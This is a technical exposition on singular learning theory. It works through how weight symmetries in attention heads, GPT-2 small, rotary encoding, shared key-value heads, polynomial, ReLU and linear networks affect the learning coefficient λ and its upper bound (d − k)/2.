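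An experiment by Tran and colleagues suggests that training does reach different points on these orbits. They took six-layer image and text models with four heads per layer, re-initialised the first attention layer and retrained it with different random seeds. They measured how much the loss rises on the straight line between two of the resulting weight vectors. Permuting the heads to match left 62–91% of the original rise on average, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also matching the continuous symmetries left about 7–12%. The experiment did not measure λ.

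The share of redundant weights depends on the number of heads. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, considers a layer with H heads of width h = E/H. Its four kinds of matrix contain 4E² weights, and its orbits have dimension 2Hh² = 2E²/H, which is a fraction 1/(2H) of the weights. One full-width head would make half of the weights redundant, compared with one in twenty-four for twelve heads. (For six heads, the fraction that is not redundant is 11/12, or about 92%. The paper gives 83% by mistake.)

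### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, an embedding width E = 768 and a head width h = 64. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 1,024 positions and 124,439,808 parameters. Its position encoding adds a vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. This changes the inputs to attention, but g still cancels, so both symmetries remain.

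If all the attention matrices have full rank, the orbit dimension is

144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.

This lowers the upper bound on λ by 589,824 (0.95% of d/2), from 62,219,904 to 61,630,080. The reduction is small because attention matrices hold only 28.3 million of the model's parameters, and one in twenty-four of those is redundant.

For the trained network, this proves only an upper bound on λ. Nobody has shown that GPT-2's excess loss has a positive definite Hessian across the orbits, and its other weights were not frozen during training. Internet text may not come from a distribution the model can realise exactly. If some matrices lack full rank, the orbits are smaller and the remaining directions need a separate calculation.

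### Biases and normalisation

GPT-2 also adds bias vectors to its queries, keys and values. The query–key symmetry still holds if the query and key biases transform together with their matrices, as Morrow shows. The key bias has no effect because it adds the same number to all of a token's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The value bias is redundant because the attention weights sum to one, so it adds a fixed vector that the layer's output bias can supply instead.

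Each head therefore has 2h redundant bias parameters, which come to 2E per layer and 18,432 in all of GPT-2 small. Deleting them would lower both d and k by 18,432, so the bound (d − k)/2 would stay the same.

Layer normalisation contributes further symmetries. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) describe a symmetry group for a complete language model, whose continuous part consists of GL(h) × GL(h) for each head. They note that this is not the whole group. For example, one can multiply γ_i and β_i by a non-zero number and divide the weights that read coordinate i by the same number. This gives E dimensions for each normalisation layer inside GPT-2's blocks, or 24 × 768 = 18,432 in total. The last normalisation layer adds none, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embedding and its output layer, so rescaling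 the output weights would also change the input embedding.

The shifts of W_K described above add 64 dimensions per head, or 9,216 in total. Together with the redundant biases and the rescalings, they raise k by 46,080 and lower the bound on λ by a further 23,040. The total reduction is still about 1% of d/2.

The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between attention layers, can also have continuous symmetries. GPT-2's smooth activation function allows no general rescaling. Many newer models use SwiGLU blocks, in which one matrix feeds a nonlinear gate and another supplies values that the gate multiplies. The two-weight rescaling applies to each hidden unit's values and outgoing weights, giving one orbit dimension per hidden unit. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, explains that rotations that mix the hidden units are not symmetries here because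 the gate acts on each unit separately and so does not commute with a rotation.

### Rotary position encoding

Rotary position encoding removes most of the query–key symmetry. It divides the h coordinates of each query and key into h/2 pairs and rotates pair j of the token at position t through the angle tθ_j. Let R(t) be the h × h matrix that performs all these rotations. The score between a query at position t and a key at position s is then, apart from the factor 1/√h,

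x_tᵀ W_Q R(s − t) W_Kᵀ x_s.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the remaining symmetries by starting from two arbitrary matrices. Replace W_Q with W_Q g and W_K with W_K f. When W_Q and W_K have full column rank, the matrix between token vectors stays the same at every offset τ = s − t only if

g R(τ) fᵀ = R(τ) for every τ.

Since R(0) is the identity, setting τ = 0 gives f = g^−T, as before. The condition then becomes g R(τ) = R(τ) g, so g must commute with every rotation.

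The standard angles θ_j are all different and the largest is 1 radian, so R(1) has h different complex eigenvalues, e^(iθ_j) and e^(−iθ_j) for each pair. A matrix commutes with R(1) only if it sends each eigenvector of R(1) to a multiple of itself. A real matrix that does this acts on each pair of coordinates separately, by a 2 × 2 block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). The block rotates and rescales the pair, and it commutes with R(τ) for every τ. Each of the h/2 pairs has two free numbers, a and b, so the group has dimension h instead of h².

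Tran and colleagues prove that if the weights have full rank and the heads have distinct query–key products, then these matrices, the value–output group and permutations of the heads account for all symmetries of an attention layer with rotary encoding. If m pairs shared the same angle, g could mix them, and their contribution would rise from 2m dimensions to 2m². The value–output symmetry keeps its h² dimensions because the rotations affect only the attention weights.

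A head of width 64 therefore has 64 + 4,096 = 4,160 orbit dimensions with rotary encoding, compared with 8,192 without it. In the small example with E = 4 and h = 2, the query–key orbit dimension falls from 4 to 2, and the upper bound on λ rises from 6 to 7.

With rotary encoding, the key bias also affects the output. It adds a term to the score that depends on the key's position, so softmax no longer cancels it. The value bias remains redundant.

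### Shared key and value heads

In grouped-query attention, which many models use to save memory, several query heads share the same key and value matrices. If g^−T acts on the shared key matrix, g must act on every query matrix in the group. Likewise, one invertible matrix acts on the shared value matrix, and its inverse acts on every matching output matrix. The number of orbit dimensions therefore depends on the number of key–value heads, not query heads.

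*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) makes this count for scalar rescalings, where g is a number c times the identity, and finds one query–key dimension per group instead of one per head. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) likewise requires a single factor for all query heads in a group. It notes that scalar rescaling is still exact under rotary encoding, because a multiple of the identity commutes with every rotation. Both papers study how rescaling affects gradients and optimisers, so they count only part of the symmetry that determines λ.

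The effects of rotary encoding and shared heads combine. The attention symmetries give the following counts for a model with the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 12 query heads per layer and a head width of 64.

| Position encoding | Key–value heads per layer | Orbit dimension k | Reduction k/2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| added to the tokens | 12 | 1,179,648 | 589,824 |
| rotary | 12 | 599,040 | 299,520 |
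| added to the tokens | 4 | 393,216 | 196,608 |
| rotary | 4 | 199,680 | 99,840 |

Sharing key–value heads also removes parameters. Going from twelve to four deletes about 9.4 million weights, which lowers d/2 by about 4.7 million. The upper bound on λ therefore falls even though the symmetry reduction is smaller.

### Invertible or orthogonal matrices

Some papers give a smaller group for queries and keys. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, first published in February 2026, allows every invertible matrix for values and outputs but only orthogonal matrices for queries and keys. Orthogonal matrices satisfy SᵀS = I and form a group of dimension h(h − 1)/2. For h = 64 the dimension is 2,016, compared with 4,096 for all invertible matrices.

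The difference arises because that paper applies the same matrix S to both W_Q and W_K. The product then becomes W_Q SSᵀ W_Kᵀ, which equals W_Q W_Kᵀ for all weights only if S is orthogonal. But W_Q and W_K are separate trainable matrices, so the keys can transform by g^−T while the queries transform by g. The correct dimension for λ is therefore h² in a standard head without rotary encoding. Using the orthogonal count for GPT-2 small would give a reduction of 440,064 instead of 589,824.

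The orthogonal count is correct if the model uses a single matrix for queries and keys, since both must then transform the same way. It also applies if the loss per sample includes a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of W_Q and W_K, as in weight decay, because an orthogonal g preserves that sum but a general invertible g does not. As with the norm-balancing penalty on the two-weight network, putting the penalty in a fixed prior instead leaves the count at h².

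*Dead-Direction Conditioners* also uses orthogonal matrices for queries and keys, with one copy per group when heads share keys. With rotary encoding, a rotation must also commute with the position rotations, which leaves one angle for each pair of coordinates, so *GaugeQuant* counts h/2 dimensions for queries and keys. The count for λ is h because each pair can also change scale.

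## Is a free action enough to make the coefficient (d − k)/2?

A free action is not enough. It gives the orbit its full dimension k, so λ is at most (d − k)/2. For equality, the orbit directions must also be the only directions in which the network's function stays constant to first order. If there are other such directions, λ is strictly smaller and may be a fraction such as 1/4.

### The missing condition

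Let J be the derivative of the map from weights to functions, so that Jv is the first-order change in the function when the weights move in direction v. Every orbit direction satisfies Jv = 0. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* calls a weight vector good if only orbit directions satisfy Jv = 0. If the orbit has dimension k, a weight vector is good exactly when J has rank d − k.

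For a solution of a realisable problem, this is the same as having a regular quotient. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the second derivative of K at the solution in direction v is the average of |Jv|²/σ² over the inputs, so it is zero only if Jv is zero on almost every input that occurs. When the weights are good, the Hessian of K therefore has exactly k flat directions and is positive definite on the remaining d − k.

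Good weight vectors are easy to find in many architectures. If a weight vector is good, so are all nearby weight vectors and all points on its orbit. In a polynomial network the entries of J are polynomials in the weights, so J can lose rank only where certain polynomial equations hold. One rank computation at a good weight vector is therefore enough to show that almost all weight vectors are good.

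However, the solutions for a particular target may all lie in the exceptional set, or some of them may.

### A free action with λ = 1/4

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit that raises its input to the power p ≥ 2, and one output:

f(x) = b aᵖ xᵖ.

For any c > 0, the operation (a, b) → (ca, c⁻ᵖb) leaves the function unchanged. Here d = 2 and k = 1, so (d − k)/2 = 1/2.

Suppose the true function is zero. Then every point with a = 0 and b ≠ 0 is a solution, and the action is free there because c⁻ᵖb = b only if c = 1. But the derivatives of b aᵖ with respect to a and b, p b aᵖ⁻¹ and aᵖ, both vanish at a = 0. So the function is constant to first order in both directions, although the orbit lies only in the b direction.

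The excess loss is a constant times b²a²ᵖ. Near a solution with b ≠ 0, it lies between two constant multiples of a²ᵖ, so λ = 1/(2p) and m = 1. For p = 2, λ is 1/4, the same as for the one-weight loss w⁴.

Removing the orbit does not change this exponent. For b > 0, the product z = a b^(1/p) is constant on each orbit, and K is a constant times z²ᵖ. Setting b = 1 gives the same one-weight model, whose coefficient is 1/(2p) even though no symmetry remains.

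Dividing out a free symmetry removes k coordinates and lowers the upper bound by k/2, which is always a multiple of 1/2. Any other fraction must therefore come from how K̄ grows in the remaining d − k coordinates of the quotient.

Graziani uses this network to show that λ can be unusually low at an ordinary point of the function space. The functions b aᵖ xᵖ form a line, and zero is a smooth point on it like any other. Yet λ is 1/2 for every non-zero target and 1/(2p) for the zero target. The local coefficient also varies among the solutions for the zero target. It is 1/2 where b = 0 and a ≠ 0, because K grows like b² there, but the global coefficient is the smallest local value, 1/(2p).

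The example also shows that the coefficient can differ from (d − k)/2 even when the function determines the weights up to symmetry. For p = 3, the function z³x³ determines z uniquely, but its first derivative with respect to z is zero at z = 0, and λ = 1/6.

### How much the coefficient can fall

Suppose J has rank R, with R < d − k. Then the Hessian of K̄ also has rank R, and a change of coordinates turns K̄ into

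x₁² + … + x_R² + g(y),

where y has d − k − R entries and g has no quadratic terms. It has no cubic terms either, because a cubic changes sign and K̄ is never negative. Therefore g(y) is at most a constant times |y|⁴.

The region K̄ < ε then contains every point whose x-coordinates are below a constant times ε^(1/2) and whose y-coordinates are below a constant times ε^(1/4). Multiplying these widths gives a volume proportional to ε^((d−k+R)/4), so

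R/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d − k + R)/4.

The lower bound on λ is half the rank of the Hessian, which holds in general. Graziani proves the upper bound for polynomial networks from a general inequality for systems of analytic functions. This upper bound is strictly below (d − k)/2 whenever R < d − k, so the rank condition is necessary as well as sufficient for λ = (d − k)/2. For each unit of missing rank, λ falls below (d − k)/2 by at least 1/4 and at most 1/2.

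In the monomial example, R = 0 and d − k = 1, so the bounds are 0 and 1/4. The value for p = 2 reaches the upper bound, and larger powers give values between the bounds.

A formula by Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, explains many of the intermediate values. It applies to models with an isolated solution, so the quotient is the natural place to use it. Suppose that R coordinates change the log-likelihood ratio to first order, and that the others first affect it at order q. If this order-q effect is linearly independent of the first-order effects in every direction, then

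λ = ½(R + (d − k − R)/q), and the multiplicity is 1.

A coordinate that first matters at order q thus counts as 1/q of a parameter. For q = 2 the formula equals the upper bound above. (Kurumadani assumes R > 0, but the monomial example follows the same pattern with R = 0 and q = p.)

A flat direction and a fractional one can occur together without any group. In *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, Kurumadani (2024) considers a mixture of two binomial distributions with two trials each. Their success probabilities are ½ + θ₁ and ½ + θ₂, and a third parameter τ shifts the mixing weights away from ½. The true distribution is a single binomial with success probability ½.

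When θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, both components equal the true distribution, so τ has no effect and the solutions form a line. K grows quadratically when θ₁ and θ₂ change the average success probability. When they move in opposite directions and keep the average fixed, only the spread changes, and K grows as the fourth power of the spread. These two directions contribute 1/2 and 1/4 to the coefficient, and τ contributes 0, so the coefficient is 3/4. A regular quotient with two coordinates would give 1, because each coordinate would contribute 1/2.

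*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for finding λ when the quotient has two coordinates and K̄ is a polynomial. The algorithm uses the Newton polygon, which is the convex hull of the points (α, β) for each term w₁^α w₂^β, together with all points above and to the right of them. In suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal α = β enters the polygon. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the boundary includes the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 4), so δ = 4/3 and λ = 3/4.

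The value of λ read from the polygon depends on the coordinates. For (w₁ − w₂)², the polygon gives δ = 1, which would mean λ = 1, but substituting u = w₁ − w₂ turns the loss into u² and shows that λ = 1/2. The algorithm finds a suitable substitution in a bounded number of steps. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also applied it to polynomial networks that repeat the same weights in every layer, and found that λ can decrease as layers are added.

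### One rank-deficient attention matrix

The exact coefficient for an attention head, (2Eh − h²)/2, requires both the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K to have full column rank. Suppose instead that W_Q has rank h but W_K has rank ρ < h. The action of the invertible h × h matrices is still free, because full column rank in W_Q alone is enough. The orbit dimension is still h², but the coefficient is smaller:

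λ = (Eh + (E − h)ρ)/2, with m = 1.

This value comes from a new calculation, not a published theorem. The calculation uses the full-rank result's assumption that K lies between two constant multiples of the squared change in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Since W_Q has rank h, it has h rows that form an invertible matrix. We can reorder the rows so that these come first, then choose g to turn them into the identity, which fixes the gauge. The remaining weights are the matrix A, formed by the other E − h transformed rows of W_Q, and the transformed key matrix B. The product then has top block Bᵀ and bottom block ABᵀ.

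Let A₀ and B₀ be the values at the solution. The top block changes by (B − B₀)ᵀ, and the bottom block changes by

(A − A₀)B₀ᵀ + A(B − B₀)ᵀ.

The second term is at most a constant times the change in the top block, so dropping it changes K by no more than a constant factor. K is therefore within a constant factor of the sum of the squared sizes of B − B₀ and (A − A₀)B₀ᵀ.

Each of the Eh entries of B contributes a square. B₀ has rank ρ, so each of the E − h rows of A − A₀ contributes only ρ squares. The other h − ρ directions in each row change W_Q without changing its product with the key matrix. These (E − h)(h − ρ) directions are flat but do not lie along the orbit. The quotient is minimally singular, not regular, and λ equals the lower bound R/2.

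For E = 4, h = 2 and ρ = 1, the coefficient is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, compared with 6 at full rank and d/2 = 8. In a head with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, E = 768 and h = 64, each lost rank lowers λ by (768 − 64)/2 = 352. The symmetry lowers λ by 64²/2 = 2,048, so a drop in rank from 64 to 58 lowers it by more than the symmetry does.

If the true product has rank below h, then at every solution at least one of the two matrices lacks full column rank. If both do, the solution has a continuous stabiliser, so the action is not free there and the formula does not apply.

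Such solutions can still determine the global coefficient. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for the global coefficients of linear networks, whose excess loss also behaves like the squared error in a matrix product. For a 4 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 4 matrix and a true product of rank 1, the formula gives λ = 5 and m = 2. This λ equals the local value above, but the multiplicity is higher. If the true product is zero, the global λ is 3.5, while the local value with W_K = 0 and W_Q of full rank is 4.

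A parity check shows that Aoyagi's formula gives a multiple of 1/2 for any depth, width and rank. Therefore, unlike the power p in the monomial network, rank deficiency does not produce odd multiples of 1/4 in the global coefficients of linear networks.

### Polynomial networks with a regular quotient

Graziani calls the weights of a polynomial network full if no hidden unit is inactive or redundant and every matrix has maximal rank. Full weights need not be good, even though the rescaling action is free on them.

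For example, *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* describes a network with two inputs, three hidden units that square their inputs, and one output. It has nine weights and three rescalings, so d − k = 6. The network computes quadratic forms in two variables, which have only three coefficients, so J has rank at most 3 and no weight vector is good. At full weights the rank is exactly 3, so λ = 3/2 rather than (d − k)/2 = 3. Every such form is a linear combination of two squares, and the third hidden unit adds redundancy that the rescalings do not include.

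Graziani's Corollary 2.5 covers architectures in which almost every function comes from finitely many orbits. It requires the target to have a solution inside the parameter domain and not to be a limit of functions from non-full weights. If every real solution in the domain is good, then λ = (d − k)/2 and m = 1. If some solution in the interior is not good, λ is smaller.

His Corollary 2.9 gives two cases in which all full weights are good. In the first, the network has one hidden layer that is no wider than the input and no narrower than the output. The power p must be at least 3, or at least 2 if the hidden and output layers have the same width. The second case, from *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026), allows any depth but needs a large power.

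Kohn and colleagues consider networks with L weight matrices, in which D is the largest width after the input layer. They prove that if

p > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

then J falls below its maximal rank exactly when some hidden unit is inactive or redundant. At all other weights, the solutions of Jv = 0 are exactly the rescaling directions.

The proof works backwards from the output. Let s_i be the polynomial that the i-th unit of the last hidden layer receives, and let δs_i be its first-order change. The change in the network's function is then a combination of the polynomials s_iᵖ and s_iᵖ⁻¹δs_i. A theorem about sums of polynomials with many repeated factors shows that, for large p, these terms can cancel only if each δs_i is a multiple of s_i. The change then only rescales each hidden unit, and the unit's outgoing weights must compensate. Subtracting this rescaling leaves the same problem for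 a network with one fewer layer.

The power required by this condition grows quickly. For a network with three weight matrices and largest width 10, the condition requires p > 72,900. It is sufficient but can be far from necessary. For the network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, it requires p > 54, although p ≥ 5 is enough. The possible first-order changes at full weights in this network are combinations of six homogeneous polynomials of degree p in two variables. The space of such polynomials has dimension p + 1, and these six are linearly independent once that dimension reaches six, at p = 5.

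### A singular function with a regular quotient

The function space can be singular at the target even though every solution is good. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* gives an example with two inputs, two hidden layers of width two, two outputs, and squaring in both hidden layers. The target has the outputs

(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

The network can compute the two squares separately. It can also compute the squares of x² + y² and 2xy and subtract to get the second output, because (x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² − (2xy)². No rescaling or permutation turns one solution into the other. A third solution uses x² − y² and 2xy but needs complex weights.

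Different solutions allow different first-order changes in the function. The changes available at two of them together span at least nine dimensions, but the function space has only eight. The target is therefore a singular point, where sheets of the function space meet.

The network has twelve weights and four rescalings, so d − k = 8. All the solutions are good, and Graziani concludes that λ = 4 and m = 1, the same as for a typical target. In this setting, λ drops at a singular function only if J loses rank at one of the solutions.

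The companion paper also constructs several solutions for singular targets in a wider family of networks. Exact computation confirms that the constructed solutions are good in nineteen architectures. This proves only λ ≤ (d − k)/2, because other real solutions for the same target might not be good.

### ReLU networks

In ReLU networks, the rank of J can differ between whole regions of the weight space. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the functional dimension of a weight vector as the number of independent ways in which small weight changes alter the function. It proves that the rescaling symmetries limit this dimension to at most d − k, in the notation used here. Weights that reach this bound satisfy the rank condition.

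Their first example has one input, two hidden units and one output, with a ReLU on the output as well:

f(x) = ReLU(e ReLU(ax + b) + f₁ ReLU(cx + d₁) + g).

There are seven parameters and two rescalings, so d − k = 5. If d₁ is negative and the other six parameters are positive, the graph is flat and then bends upwards twice. Two bend positions, two slopes and the height g describe the graph, so the functional dimension is 5.

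Now let a, b, d₁, e and g be negative and c and f₁ positive. The first hidden unit is active only for inputs at which the final ReLU outputs zero, so it never affects the result. The function is zero up to one bend and then rises in a straight line, so it has only two degrees of freedom, the position of the bend and the slope.

The rescaling action is still free at these weights, because each hidden unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights. With Gaussian noise and inputs spread over the whole line, λ is 1, but (d − k)/2 is 5/2. For the first set of signs, λ is 5/2.

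Unlike the rank-deficient attention head, this network has the same extra flat directions at all nearby weights, so they amount to additional local symmetries. Extra local symmetries also occur when several hidden units in one layer are positive on every input. ReLU then acts as the identity on them, so any invertible matrix close to the identity can mix them. For j such units, this gives j² symmetry dimensions instead of j. Including these local symmetries in the group raises k and may make the quotient regular again.

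Grigsby and colleagues also find functions for which different solutions have different functional dimensions, so one good solution is not enough to determine the global coefficient. Earlier work they summarise shows that, for most weight settings of networks with one hidden layer, the function determines the weights up to the known symmetries. For deeper networks whose layers never widen, that work proves only that some weight settings have this property.

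The rank of J also depends on the inputs. On a finite dataset, it is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. A small training set can therefore leave many directions flat that are not flat for the population loss, which defines λ.

### Trained transformers

No theorem of this kind covers trained transformers, so the figure for GPT-2 small is only an upper bound. Transformers use both attention and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Kohn and colleagues note that nobody has fully classified the weights at which J loses rank in networks with either feature. Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues can test one trained solution numerically, but it does not prove the result for the architecture.

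A rank calculation on J would not be enough either, because the Hessian of K also contains second derivatives of the network's function when the problem is not realisable. For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts w² for a quantity with true mean −1 and unit Gaussian noise. Then K = w² + ½w⁴, so λ = 1/2 at w = 0 even though the derivative of w² is zero there. If the true mean were 0, K would be ½w⁴ and λ would be 1/4. A proof for language models would therefore have to examine the curvature of the loss itself.

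Even a regular quotient might not determine the behaviour at realistic sample sizes. Suppose one quotient coordinate has excess loss μz² + z⁴, where μ is positive but small. This coordinate contributes 1/2 to λ because the μz² term is larger close to zero. But the z⁴ term is larger once the loss exceeds about μ². The free energy depends on losses of order 1/n, so the value 1/2 describes it only when n is well above 1/μ², which is a million samples for μ = 0.001.

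## What happens at weights where the action is not free?

At weights with a continuous stabiliser, the orbit's dimension k is smaller than the group's, so the upper bound (d − k)/2 on the learning coefficient is higher than where the action is free. The learning coefficient itself can be higher, the same or lower.

### Rotations of the plane

The rotations about the origin form a group of dimension one that acts on two weights. Let r be the distance of the weight vector from the origin, and take

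K = ½(r − 1)².

The solutions form a circle of radius 1. Only the identity fixes a point on this circle, so the action is free there and k = 1. The distance r is a coordinate on the quotient, and the second derivative of K with respect to r is 1, so λ = (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2.

When K = ½r², the only solution is the origin, which every rotation fixes, so its orbit is a single point and k = 0. Since r² = w₁² + w₂², the model is regular and λ = 1 = d/2. The same group lowers λ by one half in the first case but not here, because k is the dimension of the orbit, not of the group.

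The coefficient at a fixed point can also be below (d − k)/2. The loss K = r⁴ has the same symmetry and solution as ½r², but the region K < ε is a disc of area πε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

### Two weights and a target of zero

The network f(x) = abx had λ = 1/2 and m = 1 when the true output was x plus noise. If the true output is noise alone, then

K = ½(ab)²,

and the solutions are the two axes. Away from the origin the rescaling (a, b) → (ca, b/c) still acts freely. Near the point (0, b₀), for example, K behaves like ½b₀²a², so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 as before. At the origin, which every rescaling fixes, k = 0 and the upper bound is 1. But K is a product of two equally flat coordinates there, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

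In the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the area where |ab| < δ is

4δ(1 − log δ).

The area is 1.32 at δ = 0.1 and 0.224 at δ = 0.01. Since K = ½(ab)², these values correspond to ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.00005. The area shrinks by a factor of 5.9 while ε shrinks by a factor of 100, so the apparent exponent is log 5.9 / log 100, or about 0.39. With the non-zero target, the same change in ε shrank the area exactly tenfold, giving an exponent of 1/2.

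The slope of log V(ε) against log ε approaches 1/2 very slowly as ε shrinks. It reaches 0.45 at about ε = 8 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.49 only near ε = 10⁻⁴³. Fitting a straight line to volumes at realistic tolerances would therefore underestimate λ.

The logarithm comes from the length of the orbits. On the orbit ab = u with a positive, a ranges from |u| to 1 inside the square, so the orbit coordinate t = log a covers an interval of length log(1/|u|). In the proof for a free action, the orbit coordinates contributed a fixed factor |Q|. Here the corresponding factor is log(1/|u|), which grows without limit as u approaches zero. Integrating it over |u| < δ gives the log δ term.

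The rotation and the rescaling also allow different Hessians at a fixed point, where the Hessian of an invariant K must itself be invariant. Rotations preserve w₁² + w₂², so the Hessian can be positive definite. A rescaling moves (a, 0) to (ca, 0), so a quadratic term qa² must equal qc²a² for every c, which forces q = 0. The b² term vanishes for the same reason. A term in ab alone would make K negative somewhere, so the Hessian is zero. The upper bound (d − k + R)/4, where R is the rank of the Hessian, then gives λ ≤ 1/2 at the origin.

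The pattern continues for longer products of single weights, where K = ½(w₁w₂ ⋯ w_L)². At a solution where j of the L weights are zero, the group of rescalings has dimension L − 1 and the stabiliser has dimension j − 1, so k = L − j and the upper bound is j/2. However, λ is 1/2 for every j, and the multiplicity is m = j. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) describes a numerical method that measures how K grows along individual directions and then combines the results. The method recovers the exact λ and m for products of two to five weights. It fails for products of wide matrices, because their solution sets do not cross along the coordinate axes.

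### An attention head with unused width

If the true query–key product of an attention head has rank ρ, less than the head width h, the action of the invertible h × h matrices is still free at solutions where W_Q has full column rank and W_K has rank ρ. *Symmetries and Singularities* analyses a different solution, the balanced pair. In this pair, ρ columns of each factor are the product's singular vectors scaled by the square roots of the corresponding non-zero singular values, and the remaining h − ρ columns are zero.

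In coordinates aligned with the singular vectors, both factors have an invertible ρ × ρ block in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. For g to fix W_Q, its first ρ rows must be the identity followed by zeros. For g to fix W_K as well, its first ρ columns must be the identity above zeros. The remaining (h − ρ) × (h − ρ) block can be any invertible matrix, because it mixes only columns that are zero in both factors. The stabiliser therefore has dimension (h − ρ)², and the orbit has dimension

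k = h² − (h − ρ)² = ρ(2h − ρ).

The next step is to fix the gauge for the orbit directions. For any pair of factors near the balanced one, a suitable g sets the top left block of W_Q to its original value D and the two top right blocks to zero. The factors then have the form

| | First ρ columns | Last h − ρ columns |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, top ρ rows | D | 0 |
| W_Q, other rows | P | V |
| W_K, top ρ rows | B | 0 |
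| W_K, other rows | Q | Sᵀ |

The product has DBᵀ in the top left, DQᵀ in the top right, PBᵀ in the bottom left and PQᵀ + VS in the bottom right. Since D and B are invertible, the first three blocks determine B, Q and P. Changes in these blocks supply ρ(2E − ρ) coordinates u in which K grows quadratically. As in the calculation for one deficient factor, the second-order term, here PQᵀ, can be dropped. (The paper removes it exactly, with a Schur complement.) The result is the normal form

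K ≍ |u|² + |VS|²,

where ≍ means that each side is at most a constant multiple of the other, and |VS|² is the sum of the squared entries of VS. As in the full-rank case, this requires every change in the product to be visible in the attention weights.

The ρ(2E − ρ) coordinates in u, 2(E − ρ)(h − ρ) in V and S, and ρ(2h − ρ) along the orbit add up to 2Eh, as they should. The VS term is a smaller matrix factorisation with target zero. The stabiliser acts on it by (V, S) → (Vg, g⁻¹S), which is the matrix version of rescaling a and b.

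For E = 4, h = 2 and ρ = 1, V is a column of three numbers and S is a row of three, so |VS|² = |V|²|S|². *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) lists the rule that when K is a product of functions of separate weights, λ is the smaller of their coefficients, and the multiplicities add if the coefficients tie. Both |V|² and |S|² have coefficient 3/2, so the product has λ = 3/2 and m = 2. The seven coordinates in u add 7/2, so the head has λ = 5 and m = 2.

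Larger blocks need a harder calculation, which Aoyagi and Watanabe carried out in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, a linear model whose coefficient matrix is a product of two factors. As Kurumadani notes, their result covers all sizes and ranks. Theorem 2 of *Symmetries and Singularities* inserts it into the normal form and obtains

λ = ½[ρ(2E − ρ) + (E − ρ)(h − ρ) − ⌊(h − ρ)²/4⌋],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 1 if h − ρ is even and 2 if it is odd. The same values hold at every point on the orbit of the balanced pair.

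The rounded term comes from counting solutions of VS = 0. Write s = h − ρ and suppose that V has rank j. Matrices of this size and rank satisfy (E − ρ − j)(s − j) independent equations. Each of the E − ρ columns of S must also lie in the null space of V, which takes j more equations per column. The total is

(E − ρ)s − j(s − j).

By the tube argument, half of this number is an upper bound on the contribution to λ. The bound is lowest when j is as close as possible to s/2, and the exact coefficient equals this lowest bound. If s is odd, two values of j give the lowest bound, so two equally large families of solutions meet at V = S = 0. The multiplicity is then 2, as it is for K = ½(ab)², where the two axes meet in the same way at the origin.

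### Orbit size and the coefficient

The table compares five solutions for the small head with E = 4 and h = 2, which has d = 16. The first row is the full-rank case. The two rows where only W_K loses rank come from the formula for one deficient factor.

| Solution | Rank of W_Q W_Kᵀ | Orbit dimension k | (d − k)/2 | λ | m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| both factors of full rank | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
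| W_K alone of rank 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| balanced, both factors of rank 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| W_K alone zero | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| both factors zero | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3.5 | 1 |

Rows with different product ranks describe different targets, so comparisons are cleanest between rows with the same rank. Within a rank, a smaller orbit can accompany a smaller λ. For example, when the product is zero, the point with both factors zero has the smallest possible orbit and the highest upper bound, but it has the lower λ.

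Near a point where W_K is zero and W_Q has full rank, the only solutions are those with W_K = 0. This condition consists of eight equations, so λ is 8/2. Near the point where both factors are zero, there are also solutions in which both factors have rank 1 and their product is zero. These satisfy only seven equations, so they form a larger family, and λ is 7/2. A typical member of this family has the same λ as the point where both factors are zero, but its orbit has dimension 3, while the orbit of that point has dimension 0. Two solutions for the same target can therefore have equal coefficients and orbits of different dimensions.

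The effect is modest in a head with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, E = 768 and h = 64. If the true product is zero, λ falls from 24,576 when only W_K is zero to 24,064 when both factors are zero, while the upper bound (d − k)/2 rises from 47,104 to 49,152. When the true product has rank ρ, the balanced pair's coefficient is lower by ½⌊(h − ρ)²/4⌋, so the two coefficients are equal when ρ = h − 1.

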